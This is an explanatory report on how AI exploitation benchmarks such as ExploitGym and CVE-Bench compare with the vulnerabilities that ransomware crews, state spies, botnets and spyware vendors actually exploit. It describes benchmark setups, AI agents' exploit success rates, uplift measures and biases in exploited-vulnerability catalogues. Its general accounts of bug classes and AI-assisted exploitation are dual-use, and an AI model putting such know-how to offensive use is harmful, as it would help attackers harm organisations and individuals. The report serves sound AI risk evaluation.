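# Which attackers' exploited vulnerabilities should AI exploitation benchmarks be compared with?

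## Exploitation benchmarks, exploited vulnerabilities and four kinds of attacker

An AI exploitation benchmark is a set of tests that measures how often an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results) breaks into software through known programming errors. Developers and security researchers treat the scores as evidence of how much a model would help attackers. These attackers include criminal crews that extort companies, government spies, operators of large networks of hijacked devices, and firms that sell phone-hacking tools. They target different products and exploit different errors in them.

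*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 tasks built from vulnerabilities in open-source software, including video libraries, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each task ran in an isolated test environment with a two-hour limit. With standard defences switched off, the best performer at the time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for 157 tasks, about 17 percent. The benchmark includes no commercial firewalls, so this result is little evidence of whether the model would help a ransomware crew that usually enters through a company's firewall. It is more relevant to a spyware firm that attacks phones through their browsers.

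### Vulnerabilities, exploits and bug classes

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. It does no harm until someone uses an exploit, which is input or code that takes advantage of the mistake to achieve a result, such as reading a private file or running the attacker's own commands on the machine. Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit can take several steps. Wang and colleagues describe exploit writers who start from an overflow of a few bytes, work up to reading and writing memory at will, and only then run their own code.

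Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2024-4223. According to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a web page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the bodies that assign these numbers include software vendors, open-source projects and research groups. A CVE number means that someone has reported the flaw, whether or not anyone has attacked it.

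It also matters whether attackers exploit a vulnerability before or after its patch is public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-day attacks, counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. An n-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit after the patch is out, which works because many owners are slow to install it. N-days are easier to exploit because the patch shows where the mistake was. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the vulnerability-tracking company KEVIntel, claims in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them all* (2026) that attackers already use AI to work backwards from patches to exploits.

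Programmers make many kinds of mistake, but four families, called bug classes, recur often. In an injection bug, the program treats a stranger's text as an instruction. A clerk would make the same mistake by copying whatever customers write on an order form into the warehouse's job list, so that a customer could write "leave the back door open tonight" and the staff would do it. In a router, the form might be a settings page and the job list the device's command line, in which case the bug is called a command injection.

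Programs often convert complicated data into a string of bytes to send it somewhere, and the receiving program rebuilds the original from the bytes, a step called deserialization. OWASP's *Deserialization of untrusted data* defines the error as rebuilding data from an untrusted source without enough checking that the result will be valid. An attacker can then send bytes that make the receiving program do something harmful as it rebuilds the data.

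An authentication bypass lets an attacker use a protected function without proving who they are. Memory corruption occurs when a program writes outside the memory it reserved, or keeps using memory it has already released (a "use-after-free"). An attacker can exploit an out-of-bounds write by choosing input that overwrites nearby data, like someone filling in a paper form with a surname long enough to run into the "amount payable" box.

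These classes take different work to exploit. Charrier and colleagues note that command injection and deserialization bugs often let an attacker run code reliably without the complexity of a memory corruption exploit. They found command injection and SQL injection (where a database runs an attacker's input as part of a query) common in web-facing enterprise appliances, which are sealed hardware or virtual machines sold with the software already installed. Use-after-free bugs were a leading route into browsers and operating-system kernels. The skill an attacker needs therefore depends largely on the product they target, and an agent's success with one bug class is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

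### How a benchmark checks that an attack worked

Many exploitation benchmarks run in containers. A container packages a program with the files and settings it needs and separates it from the rest of the computer, so any researcher can start an identical copy and delete it afterwards.

For an ordinary program such as FFmpeg, which processes video, Wang and colleagues compile a version that still has the bug and run it in a container under a user account with minimal rights. The agent receives the source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. The container also holds a flag, which is a secret string, new for each target, that no legitimate use of the program reveals. A small helper program can read the flag, and the agent can start the helper only by running its own code inside the target. An agent that submits the correct string has therefore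 succeeded in running its own code there.

The agent may have got the flag through an easier hole in the same program, or by reproducing an exploit that someone had already published. A second AI agent therefore reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the intended bug played no real part. For the Linux kernel, the team uses a full virtual machine because ordinary containers share a kernel with the computer they run on. The team can also switch common defences on and off, such as the one that shuffles where a program sits in memory. Success rates fall substantially with the defences on.

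*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) checks for damage instead of a flag. One task uses CVE-2024-4223, a flaw in a WordPress plugin for online courses. Several of the plugin's functions lacked a permission check, so visitors without an account could add, change or delete data. The website and its database run in separate containers. After the attack, an automatic grader checks for eight standard attacks, for example by testing whether the site still responds, whether a new file has appeared in an agreed place and whether the table of posts has changed. Any one of the eight counts as success. The agent works either with or without the public description of the bug. Zhu and colleagues call the setting without the description "zero-day", although every bug in the set already had a public CVE entry.

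Other benchmarks measure steps toward an exploit. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tests whether an agent can build specified "primitives", the intermediate powers over memory that people combine into a full exploit, in Linux and Windows kernels. The agents could trigger bugs and crash the kernel, but mostly failed to turn the crash into control. *ExploitBench* (2026) places each attempt on an ordered scale of capabilities, which distinguishes an agent that stalls early from one that nearly finishes.

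All of this requires a target that researchers can copy, run cheaply and share. Zhu and colleagues accepted only free and open-source web applications, and dropped bugs that depend on a particular platform, such as Windows, or that they could not reproduce. Each remaining task still took them between 5 and 24 hours. These selection rules are sensible for a repeatable test, but they also determine which software the score covers.

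### What the four attackers want

Security researchers call a group that attacks computer systems a threat actor. Sorting threat actors by business or mission is more helpful for understanding which products they attack than sorting them by country, skill or technique, because a group chooses its targets largely by what it wants from a break-in.

A ransomware crew locks a company's files, copies them, or both, and demands money to restore them or keep quiet. Almost any victim with money will do, so the crew looks for products that many such organisations run and that lead quickly to data whose loss or publication would seriously harm them. In one campaign that Charrier and colleagues describe, attackers claiming affiliation with the CL0P extortion brand exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and orders, then emailed executives in bulk to say that they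 had stolen the companies' data.

State espionage groups want lasting, secret access to particular networks, so being noticed is a failure even if the break-in succeeded. Edge devices (the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers at the border of a network) are attractive to them because intruders there are hard to detect. Most of these devices lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, as Charrier and colleagues point out.

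A botnet operator controls a collection of hijacked devices and uses them or rents them out, typically to flood websites with traffic or to disguise where other people's connections come from. A single home router is worth almost nothing to the operator, who therefore wants many devices and needs a cheap exploit that runs unattended against every exposed device of the same model. Operators therefore tend to target old internet-connected equipment whose owners never update it.

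Commercial spyware vendors, which Google's reports call "commercial surveillance vendors", sell hacking tools to governments. Their customers often want the contents of one person's phone. Phones and browsers have strong defences, so vendors usually need an exploit chain, a series of exploits that must all work one after another. One exploit might run code in the browser, another might escape the browser's confinement, and a third might take over the operating system. Exploit chains are expensive, but customers pay enough to make them worthwhile. Charrier and colleagues name Intellexa as a prolific buyer and user of zero-days.

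These categories overlap, and they fit operations somewhat better than organisations. The same Google review mentions a Russian group, publicly known as RomCom, that has run both espionage and money-making operations, and spyware vendors' customers are themselves states.

### Uplift is a difference

Uplift is what an attacker achieves with AI minus what the same attacker achieves without it. A benchmark score is evidence only about the first quantity. AI developers also use the word in this comparative sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability, which is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled person beyond what public research and tools already offer. In the same framework, the company proposes to measure uplift with controlled trials in which one group has the model and another does not.

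An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose an espionage group can write exploits for 60 out of 100 bugs on its own and 65 with a model's help. A small criminal crew can write exploits for 3 on its own and 18 with the same model. The uplift is 5 bugs for the espionage group and 15 for the crew, a difference that no score for the model alone could show. The gap is far wider in relative terms, with the espionage group's output rising by about 8 percent and the crew's rising sixfold.

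Published work describes uplift in both relative and absolute terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines uplift in the volume of attacks as a ratio, attempts times attackers with AI divided by the same product without AI. The ratio was largest in phishing and data breach scenarios, while in the espionage scenario current AI lowered the number of attacks. These results come from a risk model, not counts of real attacks, but they show how much the answer can depend on the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which concerns biological risks, cautions against relying on ratios alone. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when it is backed by specialists and advanced laboratories.

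Writing exploits is also only one part of an attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages, from choosing targets to composing deceptive messages, have needed skilled people, and that a shortage of them has limited attacks. A criminal group that already buys working exploits but lacks people to negotiate ransoms would gain little from an AI that is better at writing exploits.

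The hypothetical calculations above also assume that the 100 bugs are in products the group attacks. If they aren't, the spies' 5 and the crew's 15 are almost useless to them, whatever the model scored. Checking this requires a record of what attackers have exploited.

### CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

An exploited-vulnerability catalogue is a list of CVEs for which someone has evidence of real attacks. The best known is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of active exploitation, and there is a clear action for the product's owner to take, usually installing an update. If the maker no longer supports the product, the action can be to take it off the network.

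The second condition is the most demanding. CISA counts attacks that failed because the target was not vulnerable, as well as attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders put online to attract intruders. It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration that an exploit is possible. SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA’s KEV with this form* cites an account from 2023 in which CISA officials described "chasing whispers of exploitation" online and doing detective work to confirm them. In 2026 the agency opened a form through which researchers and vendors can submit evidence directly.

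Entries vary a lot. In June 2026 CISA (2026) added a flaw in Splunk Enterprise, a program for searching and analysing a company's logs, in which a critical function had no authentication. Computer Weekly's *Flaws in Google, Microsoft products added to Cisa catalogue* reports that in a single week of February the agency listed a new use-after-free zero-day in Chrome's browser engine and a Windows buffer overflow from 2008, both of which are memory corruption bugs.

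CISA built the list to tell US agencies what to patch. It began in 2021 as part of a binding order to federal civilian agencies, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that the order that replaced it in June 2026 still uses KEV status as one of four criteria for how fast they must act. That purpose affects what the list contains. Dewhurst, whose company publishes a competing catalogue and so has an interest in saying this, told Help Net Security that KEV is authoritative but incomplete and leans towards what federal agencies use. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, add that it records exploitation only after the fact and may miss targeted attacks that nobody has disclosed. Because of this last gap, KEV probably misses more of what spies and spyware vendors do than of what botnets do,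 since a botnet attacks every reachable device and sooner or later hits a honeypot.

An entry identifies the vendor and product, describes the flaw, and gives the required action and a deadline. It flags known use in ransomware campaigns, but it does not name the group behind an attack or give the number of victims. Each vulnerability gets a single entry, whether one spy agency used it once or botnets constantly use it against routers.

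## What a reference distribution is and what it counts

A reference distribution is a set of categories with a share for each, describing what one stated attacker exploited in a stated period. Each category pairs a product type with a bug class, such as "firewall, authentication bypass" or "browser, memory corruption". The definition also needs a unit of count, because "30 percent of exploitation" could mean 30 percent of the bugs, of the break-ins or of the victims. If $n(c)$ is the number of units in category $c$, the share of that category is

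$$p(c) = \frac{n(c)}{\sum_{k} n(k)}$$

where the sum runs over all categories, so the shares add up to 1. The benchmark mix follows from the same formula, with the benchmark's tasks as the units.

Every unit has to go in exactly one category, but some bugs fit more than one. *KEVology*, an analysis of CISA's catalogue by its former section chief, Beardsley, mentions Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many hundreds of Java-based products contain. A researcher can file it under server software or under whichever product the attacker broke into, and the choice changes the categories' shares. The shares also depend on how fine the categories are. *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), a half-yearly review by the security company Recorded Future, sorts exploited CVEs into 83 types of programming error, none with more than 6 percent of the total. It lists code injection and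 operating-system command injection separately, with 13 and 11 CVEs out of 215. Merged into one injection category, they would make up 11 percent.

Most published counts give product types and bug classes separately, but the definition requires a count for each combination of the two. In Google's review of 2025, Charrier and colleagues put 14 of 90 zero-days in edge devices and describe roughly 35 percent of the 90 as memory corruption. Given only those figures, anywhere from none to all 14 of the edge-device zero-days could be memory corruption bugs.

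### How the unit changes the shares

Suppose a ransomware crew exploits ten CVEs in a year (the numbers are invented). One is an injection bug in a file-transfer server, which companies use to exchange documents with partners. Four are authentication bypasses in firewalls. The other five are memory corruption bugs in desktop programs, which the crew attacks with emailed documents. An attempt is one exploit sent to one machine, an intrusion is one successful break-in, and a victim is an organisation whose data the crew steals.

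| Category | CVEs | Attempts | Intrusions | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer server, injection | 1 (10%) | 20,000 (10%) | 120 (60%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Firewall, authentication bypass | 4 (40%) | 170,000 (85%) | 60 (30%) | 80 (4%) |
| Desktop program, memory corruption | 5 (50%) | 10,000 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (1%) |
| Total | 10 | 200,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Most of the attempts are against firewalls because the crew tries every firewall it can find on the internet, although most owners have installed the patch. The file-transfer servers hold documents from many organisations, so 120 break-ins there produce 1,900 victims. A benchmark containing only memory corruption tasks in desktop programs would match half of this crew's exploitation when counted by CVE and 1 percent when counted by victims.

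Counting CVEs can make a campaign look smaller or larger than it was. The CL0P-branded campaign against Oracle customers used two CVEs, and its extortion emails went to hundreds of organisations, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. That campaign adds only two entries to a catalogue. Several of the phone exploit chains that Google's team found in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities, so a single compromised phone could add three. Recorded Future also links a single campaign, StrikeShark, to 13 CVEs in products from Microsoft, Fortinet, Cisco and others. Those make up 6 percent of all the exploited CVEs in its half-year list, regardless of how many networks the campaign reached.

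Some exploited bugs have no CVE, so a CVE count leaves them out. Charrier and colleagues describe a three-step exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance. It could bypass the login, run commands through a deserialization bug, and then take full control of the device through a third bug. SonicWall had quietly patched the deserialization bug in March 2024 without assigning it a CVE, so a CVE count would include only two of the three bugs.

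CVE counts also mix bugs that let an attacker in with bugs that are useful only once the attacker is inside. Beardsley filtered the 1,488 entries in CISA's catalogue in January 2026 for bugs that an attacker can exploit over a network, without a login or any action by the victim, and that give extensive power to alter the system. Only 483, about 32 percent, met these criteria. A count of intrusions by point of entry would leave out many of the rest, such as a Windows bug that gives an ordinary user account administrator rights.

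Despite these problems, nearly every public source counts CVEs. An exception is the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs honeypots around the world. According to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, a page that compares lists of exploited vulnerabilities, Shadowserver ranks its 1,307 entries by the number of distinct internet addresses seen each day, which is closer to a count of attempts. Counting CVEs makes comparison with benchmarks easier, because a benchmark task is also normally built around one vulnerability. But a CVE count measures the variety of bugs an attacker exploits and is a poor guide to where the attacker does the most damage.

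### Pooled counts that disagree

The simplest available numbers pool all attackers together, so they can't serve as the reference distribution for any one attacker. They are also inconsistent with each other.

Google's review counts 90 zero-days that became public in 2025. Charrier and colleagues combined their own investigations with outside reports they considered reliable, up to 31 December 2025, and they caution that later discoveries may change the numbers. Enterprise products had 43 of the zero-days, including 21 in security and networking products. The other 47 were in products for end users, including 39 in operating systems for computers and phones.

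VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence, keeps a much larger catalogue than CISA's. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation between January and June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports 163 in content management systems (the software behind many websites, such as WordPress), the largest category, 68 in edge devices, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software.

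Operating systems therefore make up 43 percent of Google's count and 9 percent of VulnCheck's. Someone could cite Google's count to defend a benchmark full of kernel bugs, or VulnCheck's to criticize it.

Much of the difference comes from what each company includes. Google leaves out n-days, while VulnCheck adds a CVE when evidence of exploitation first appears, however old the bug is. Of VulnCheck's 495 CVEs, 55 were more than four years old. Only 116, or 23 percent, had evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published, which is a rough proxy for a zero-day. A low-effort attack on an old WordPress plugin counts in VulnCheck's list but not in Google's. The periods also differ, but six months can hardly explain a gap this wide.

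The similar shares for edge devices, 16 percent for Google and 14 percent for VulnCheck, are weak evidence that the two sources agree.

VulnCheck's edge category includes both corporate firewalls and home routers from makers such as D-Link and TOTOLINK, so a similar percentage in another source can cover quite different devices.

The shares also depend on which bugs are given CVE numbers. VulnCheck found that the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 closely follows the growth in WordPress plugin entries, which came after three WordPress security firms began assigning CVE numbers on a large scale. Two of those firms, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation for 90 of the 495. Attackers do target content management systems, and Australia's signals intelligence agency has warned of a large campaign against them. But an attack on a plugin is counted only once somebody has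 numbered the bug. VulnCheck affects its own figures in the same way. Garrity writes in *State of Exploitation 2026*, the company's review of the previous year, that it spent considerable time assigning CVEs to bugs in camera systems. In that review, edge devices ranked first and content management systems second, but six months later the order had reversed.

CISA's selection is narrower. It added 245 entries in 2025, while VulnCheck added 884. Beardsley says entries must also be relevant to US federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly enough to include critical infrastructure. The requirement that owners have a workable remedy also excludes some vulnerabilities whose exploitation is well documented. When he wrote, the catalogue still lacked the Windows flaw that BlackLotus exploited, because CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows.

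Recorded Future covers the same six months as VulnCheck but finds 215 exploited CVEs, and it ranks them by vendor. Microsoft leads with 40, followed by Red Hat with 15, Cisco with 13, Vercel with 11 and Fortinet with 9. A vendor ranking is a poor guide to which types of product are exploited, because bugs in a single product can put a company in the top five. All 11 of Vercel's bugs are in Next.js, a framework for building websites, and 8 of Cisco's 13 are in one line of network management software. WordPress plugins come from many small developers, so even a large number of exploited plugins would barely show in a vendor ranking. Recorded Future's list almost certainly lacks many of them anyway, since it has only 127 entries outside the top five vendors and VulnCheck has 163 in content management systems alone.

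### Attribution and detection

To build a reference distribution for one attacker, somebody must first work out who exploited each bug. Google attributed 42 of its 90 zero-days, or 47 percent. The Record reports that Google linked 18 of these to commercial spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups. Google linked the other 9 to financially motivated groups. SecurityWeek counts three of the 18 spyware vendor attributions and three of the 15 state attributions as only "likely".

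These are small numbers to divide into categories. The financially motivated group has 9 zero-days, so one more changes a share in its distribution by about 10 percentage points. Crossing five product types with four bug classes would give 20 categories for those 9 zero-days.

The 48 unattributed zero-days add a larger uncertainty. Suppose investigators trace ten bugs to an espionage group, and five of them, or 50 percent, are in edge devices. If the group also exploited ten of the unattributed bugs, the true share could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. The unattributed cases are also unlikely to be a random sample, because investigators probably recognise established groups with familiar tools more easily than newcomers. This would tilt the shares towards the products that established groups prefer.

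Attribution also depends on how analysts group attackers. Google's count of 18 cases for spyware vendors includes attacks by their customers, who are mainly states. Moving all 18 to the states would raise the state total from 15 to 33 and give phones and browsers a much larger share of it. Several attackers can also exploit the same bug. Google found a criminal group with links to Evil Corp exploiting CVE-2025-8088 in the same period as a cluster it suspects overlaps with RomCom.

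Garrity found that vulnerabilities tended to be linked to ransomware some time after the first reports of their exploitation, and expected the number of 2025 vulnerabilities with ransomware links to keep growing. This delay makes ransomware look like a smaller part of recent exploitation than it is. It also gives too much weight to older vulnerabilities, and the products they affect, in a ransomware distribution that covers several years.

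Intrusions on edge devices are hard to detect, let alone attribute, so Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 for these devices is probably too low. If the true number were 28 and the rest of the count were complete, the share of edge devices would rise from 16 to 27 percent. An undercount would matter most for attackers who favour these devices, including state espionage groups.

Counts that rely on internet sensors have a different bias. A honeypot records only attacks that reach it over the network. An older analysis, GreyNoise's *Getting a Leg Up on Initial Access Ransomware*, found that the company had sensor tags for only about 35 percent of the CVEs that CISA linked to ransomware, because most of the others were not suited to remote entry. Sensor data therefore overstates the share of bugs that attackers try against everyone and understates the share they use inside a network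 or against a chosen person.

Skilled attackers also hide their work. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of Google's zero-days in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues credit better browser defences, but they also believe attackers have become harder to observe. If researchers missed browser attacks as a result, the browser share is too low, and the spyware vendors' share probably is too. The phone count is harder to interpret because secrecy lowers it, while long exploit chains raise it by using several vulnerabilities in one attack. Researchers found more complete chains in 2025 than before, so the rise from 9 mobile zero-days in 2024 to 15 in 2025 is weak evidence that attacks on phones increased.

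Software makers also differ in how much they disclose. Garrity notes that Microsoft, Apple and Android often report exploitation when they publish security advisories. This probably gives operating systems a larger share than they would have if every software maker did the same.

### CISA's ransomware field

CISA's catalogue is the easiest public source for separating one type of attacker from the rest. In October 2023, CISA added a column for vulnerabilities "Known to be Used in Ransomware Campaigns" (CISA, 2023). The column marks each entry "Known" or "Unknown". According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot updates*, this shows whether the agency is aware of an association with ransomware.

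CISA labels a vulnerability's ransomware use "Known" or "Unknown", with no label for "no". According to *VulnerabilityCisaDetails*, technical documentation from the software company N-able, "Unknown" means that CISA lacks confirmation of ransomware use. It would be a mistake to treat these entries as a "non-ransomware" group, because they can include bugs that ransomware crews exploited without CISA learning of it, as well as bugs that spies, botnets or spyware vendors exploited. "Known" doesn't rule out other attackers. Google's team attributes exploitation of CVE-2025-0282, a flaw in Ivanti's products, to a Chinese espionage group, and CISA marked the same flaw "Known" in May 2025.

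*CISA KEV Catalog Expands*, from Uzbekistan's computer emergency team (UZCERT), gives the latest full count. At the end of 2025, 304 of the 1,484 entries, or 20.5 percent, had a ransomware link. The share is much lower among newer entries. AI OSINT's *CISA KEV in early 2026* (2026) reports roughly 22 to 24 percent for entries added from 2021 to 2024, 10.2 percent for 2025, and 3 of the 47 entries added in the first two months of 2026. In YMS360's *Full CISA KEV catalog*, a third-party copy from September 2026, one of the 50 newest entries has the ransomware label.

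Changes to older entries in CISA's KEV catalogue suggest that much of the apparent decline in ransomware crews' use of software vulnerabilities is due to delayed recording. GreyNoise's *Unmasking CISA's Hidden KEV Ransomware Updates* compared daily copies of the catalogue throughout 2025 and found 59 entries where CISA had changed ransomware use from "Unknown" to "Known" without an announcement. The quickest change came after one day and the slowest after 1,353 days. CISA made fourteen of the changes on a single day in May, so their dates probably reflect when it updated its records more than when the attacks took place.

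GreyNoise's list gives the date each entry joined the catalogue, and 24 of the 59 joined in 2025. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* also puts the total number of that year's additions with a ransomware link at 24, so apparently none of them had the label when CISA added them.

Another 14 of the 59 were among the 186 entries CISA added in 2024. Without those late changes, the 2024 rate would be about 15 percent instead of 22 to 24. The 2025 entries were at about 10 percent at the same age, so there may also be a real decline, but a much smaller one than in the raw figures. In January 2026 CISA changed four more entries, all with CVE numbers from 2024. A ransomware distribution built from this field is therefore safer if it leaves out roughly the last two years of additions, though it will then miss any products that ransomware crews have started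 targeting since.

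## What ransomware and extortion crews exploit

CISA's ransomware label often arrives late, but VulnCheck keeps a record of its own. Condon, Baines and Black (2026), in *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, count 39 CVEs that became public in 2025 and that ransomware crews had exploited by the end of that year. At least 17 ransomware families took part. Counting older bugs too, VulnCheck added more than 50 CVEs with ransomware links to its catalogue in 2025, against CISA's 24. The 39 new ones fall into these product types:

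| Product type | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise software | 15 | 38% |
| Drivers | 8 | 21% |
| Network edge devices | 7 | 18% |
| Virtualization | 3 | 8% |
| File transfer | 2 | 5% |
| Other | 4 | 10% |

Enterprise software includes the servers where companies keep documents, accounts and backups, from makers such as Microsoft, SAP, Oracle and Commvault. Most of it is closed-source, which is one reason benchmarks built from open-source projects leave it out.

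Crews exploit the eight driver CVEs differently from the rest. A driver is a small program that controls a piece of hardware and runs with very high privileges. A crew that is already inside a Windows machine can install a genuine but flawed driver, then exploit the flaw to gain more privileges or shut down the security software. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver". Users of the Akira ransomware did it with a driver from ThrottleStop, a tool for adjusting processor speed. Because the victim need not have had the flawed product, these CVEs are poor evidence of which products a crew's victims run.

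Thirty-nine vulnerabilities is a small number, only 0.08 percent of the year's CVEs, and many of them are related. Five are in Paragon Software drivers, four in Microsoft SharePoint, three in the remote-support tool SimpleHelp, three in VMware's ESXi and two in Oracle's E-Business Suite. These five groups appear to account for 17 of the 39, so counting each group as one case leaves about 27 separate cases. Without the Paragon bugs, the driver share would fall from 21 to 9 percent.

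### Firewalls and VPN gateways

VulnCheck's figure of 18 percent understates the importance of edge devices to ransomware crews. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 CVEs that attackers probably used to get in, drawn from the 2025 ransomware incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated. Six of these, or 46 percent, are in firewalls and VPN gateways from Fortinet, SonicWall, Palo Alto Networks and Citrix. The other seven are in SharePoint (two), the Veritas backup program (two), SAP NetWeaver, a Zoho password-reset tool and the file-transfer server CrushFTP.

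The two lists differ mainly because of the bugs' age. Five of Google's six edge-device bugs became public before 2025, one of them in 2019, so they could not appear in a count of new CVEs. VulnCheck's list also includes driver and virtualization bugs, which crews use after breaking in. Excluding them would raise its edge-device share to 25 percent.

Edge devices account for 18 percent of new ransomware CVEs and 46 percent of CVEs used for entry, and their share is higher still when counting intrusions instead of CVEs. Sadayappan and colleagues found that firewalls and VPN gateways were the target in most of the incidents that began with a confirmed or suspected exploit. The share of intrusions is the most relevant figure for judging whether AI would help a crew get into more companies, though it comes from one firm's clients.

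Virtualization shows a similar gap for a different reason. A hypervisor such as ESXi runs many virtual computers on one physical computer, so an attacker who encrypts its storage locks all of them. Virtualization makes up 8 percent of VulnCheck's ransomware CVEs, yet Sadayappan and colleagues saw attackers target it in about 43 percent of intrusions, up from 29 percent in 2024. Many of these attackers probably didn't need a hypervisor bug. Several changed the main administrator password on ESXi hosts, which anyone with stolen administrator rights can do.

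Backups matter to crews because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which intruders took over backup servers, extracted passwords from their databases and wiped millions of stored backup objects. The vulnerability that let such intruders in may have been in a different product.

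### Bug classes

Counts by bug class are scarcer than counts by product. These are some of the 2025 bugs for which Condon and colleagues describe both the flaw and its users:

| Product | Purpose | Bug | Known ransomware use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet FortiOS | Firewall and VPN gateway | Authentication bypass | Six named families |
| Microsoft SharePoint | Document server | Deserialization | About six families |
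| SAP NetWeaver | Platform for business applications | Unrestricted file upload | Four groups |
| SimpleHelp | Remote support | Path traversal | Play, Medusa and others |
| Oracle WebLogic | Application server | Missing authentication | Hunters International |

Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to expose, usually by putting an instruction to go up one level in a file name. The SAP flaw let a stranger upload files to the server, including files that gave them remote control of it.

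None of the five is a memory corruption bug. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) similarly reports that prominent ransomware campaigns exploited deserialization and authentication bypass flaws in file-transfer systems, collaboration platforms and edge appliances. But a table of the best-known bugs overrepresents bugs that are easy to exploit, because easy exploits spread to more groups.

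An older study supports this explanation. Recorded Future's *Patterns and Targets for Ransomware Exploitation of Vulnerabilities* (2024) covers 87 vulnerabilities that ransomware groups exploited between 2017 and 2023. Input validation errors and path traversal were the most common types, with nine vulnerabilities each, followed by out-of-bounds writes, a form of memory corruption, with eight. The bugs that many groups exploited almost always needed only a few lines of code sent over the web, while those that a single group exploited tended to need something custom-built. For instance, LockBit was the only group to exploit an out-of-bounds write in FortiOS that, according to Fortinet, required a "deep understanding" of the system and its hardware.

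Memory corruption bugs account for at least 9 percent of the CVEs on the older ransomware list. That share would probably be smaller if each CVE were counted once for every group that exploited it.

### Zero-days and private exploits

Condon and colleagues report that 22 of the 39 ransomware CVEs in 2025 (56.4 percent) were discovered because financially motivated attackers were already exploiting them. In 2024, the figure was 33 percent of 52, or about 17 CVEs. Zero-days therefore rose by only about five, while other ransomware CVEs fell by half, from about 35 to 17. Late attribution may account for some of that fall. The 2025 share is also sensitive to clusters, since reclassifying five related bugs would change it by 13 percentage points.

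Google's count is much lower. Charrier and colleagues link nine zero-days of 2025 to financially motivated groups, and only two of those were used in operations that reportedly led to ransomware. The total for such groups was ten in 2023 and five in 2024. Some of the missing cases may be among the 48 zero-days that Google could not attribute. Analysts can also disagree about which attackers count as criminals. For example, Microsoft named three China-linked groups behind attacks on SharePoint, and one of them used the bugs to install Warlock ransomware. Nine is probably too low, but 22 is weak evidence that ransomware crews now mostly rely on zero-days. Sadayappan and colleagues also found that most exploitation in the incidents they studied involved bugs from before 2025.

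About a third of the 39 CVEs still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, although the crews had working exploits that they kept private. The number of such CVEs was similar in 2024, and their share rose only because the total fell. One of them is a deserialization bug in GoAnywhere, a file-transfer product. Researchers published code for it, but the code works only with a private key that they do not have, and nobody has explained how the attackers got the key.

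Public exploit research concentrates on different software from what ransomware crews attack. Eight of the ten 2025 CVEs with the most public exploits were in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and study the patch. Condon and colleagues found that the most researched bugs overlapped less with those used by ransomware crews than with those used by other named threat groups. An AI agent that can reproduce well-documented exploits would be little help to crews on bugs for which they already have private exploits. It could be more help to a crew that lacks those exploits, if it can develop them from the product and its patch alone.

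### The Oracle E-Business Suite campaign

The CL0P-branded campaign against Oracle's customers began weeks before the extortion emails of late September 2025. Charrier and colleagues date suspicious activity in customers' systems to 10 July, and exploitation of at least one unpatched flaw to 9 August. On 2 October, Oracle first suggested that the attackers may have used bugs it had fixed in July. The next day a rival group, Shiny Hunters, published an exploit and complained that CL0P had used something Shiny Hunters had intended for its own operations. Oracle disclosed CVE-2025-61882 on 4 October and a second zero-day, CVE-2025-61884, about a week later.

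The first of these CVEs is hard to place in one category. Condon and colleagues found that it covered half a dozen different mistakes, including a path traversal, two kinds of injection and a flaw that makes the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. They argue that Oracle should have split it into several CVEs. The US National Vulnerability Database files it under "improper authentication". A reference distribution based on this label would count it as one authentication bypass in a business server, although the attack apparently needed several bugs in sequence. An agent that does well on single authentication-bypass tasks could still fail at this attack. Mandiant's investigators also could not say which CVE corresponded to which step of the attack, and Condon and colleagues think the leaked exploit fits the second CVE better than the first.

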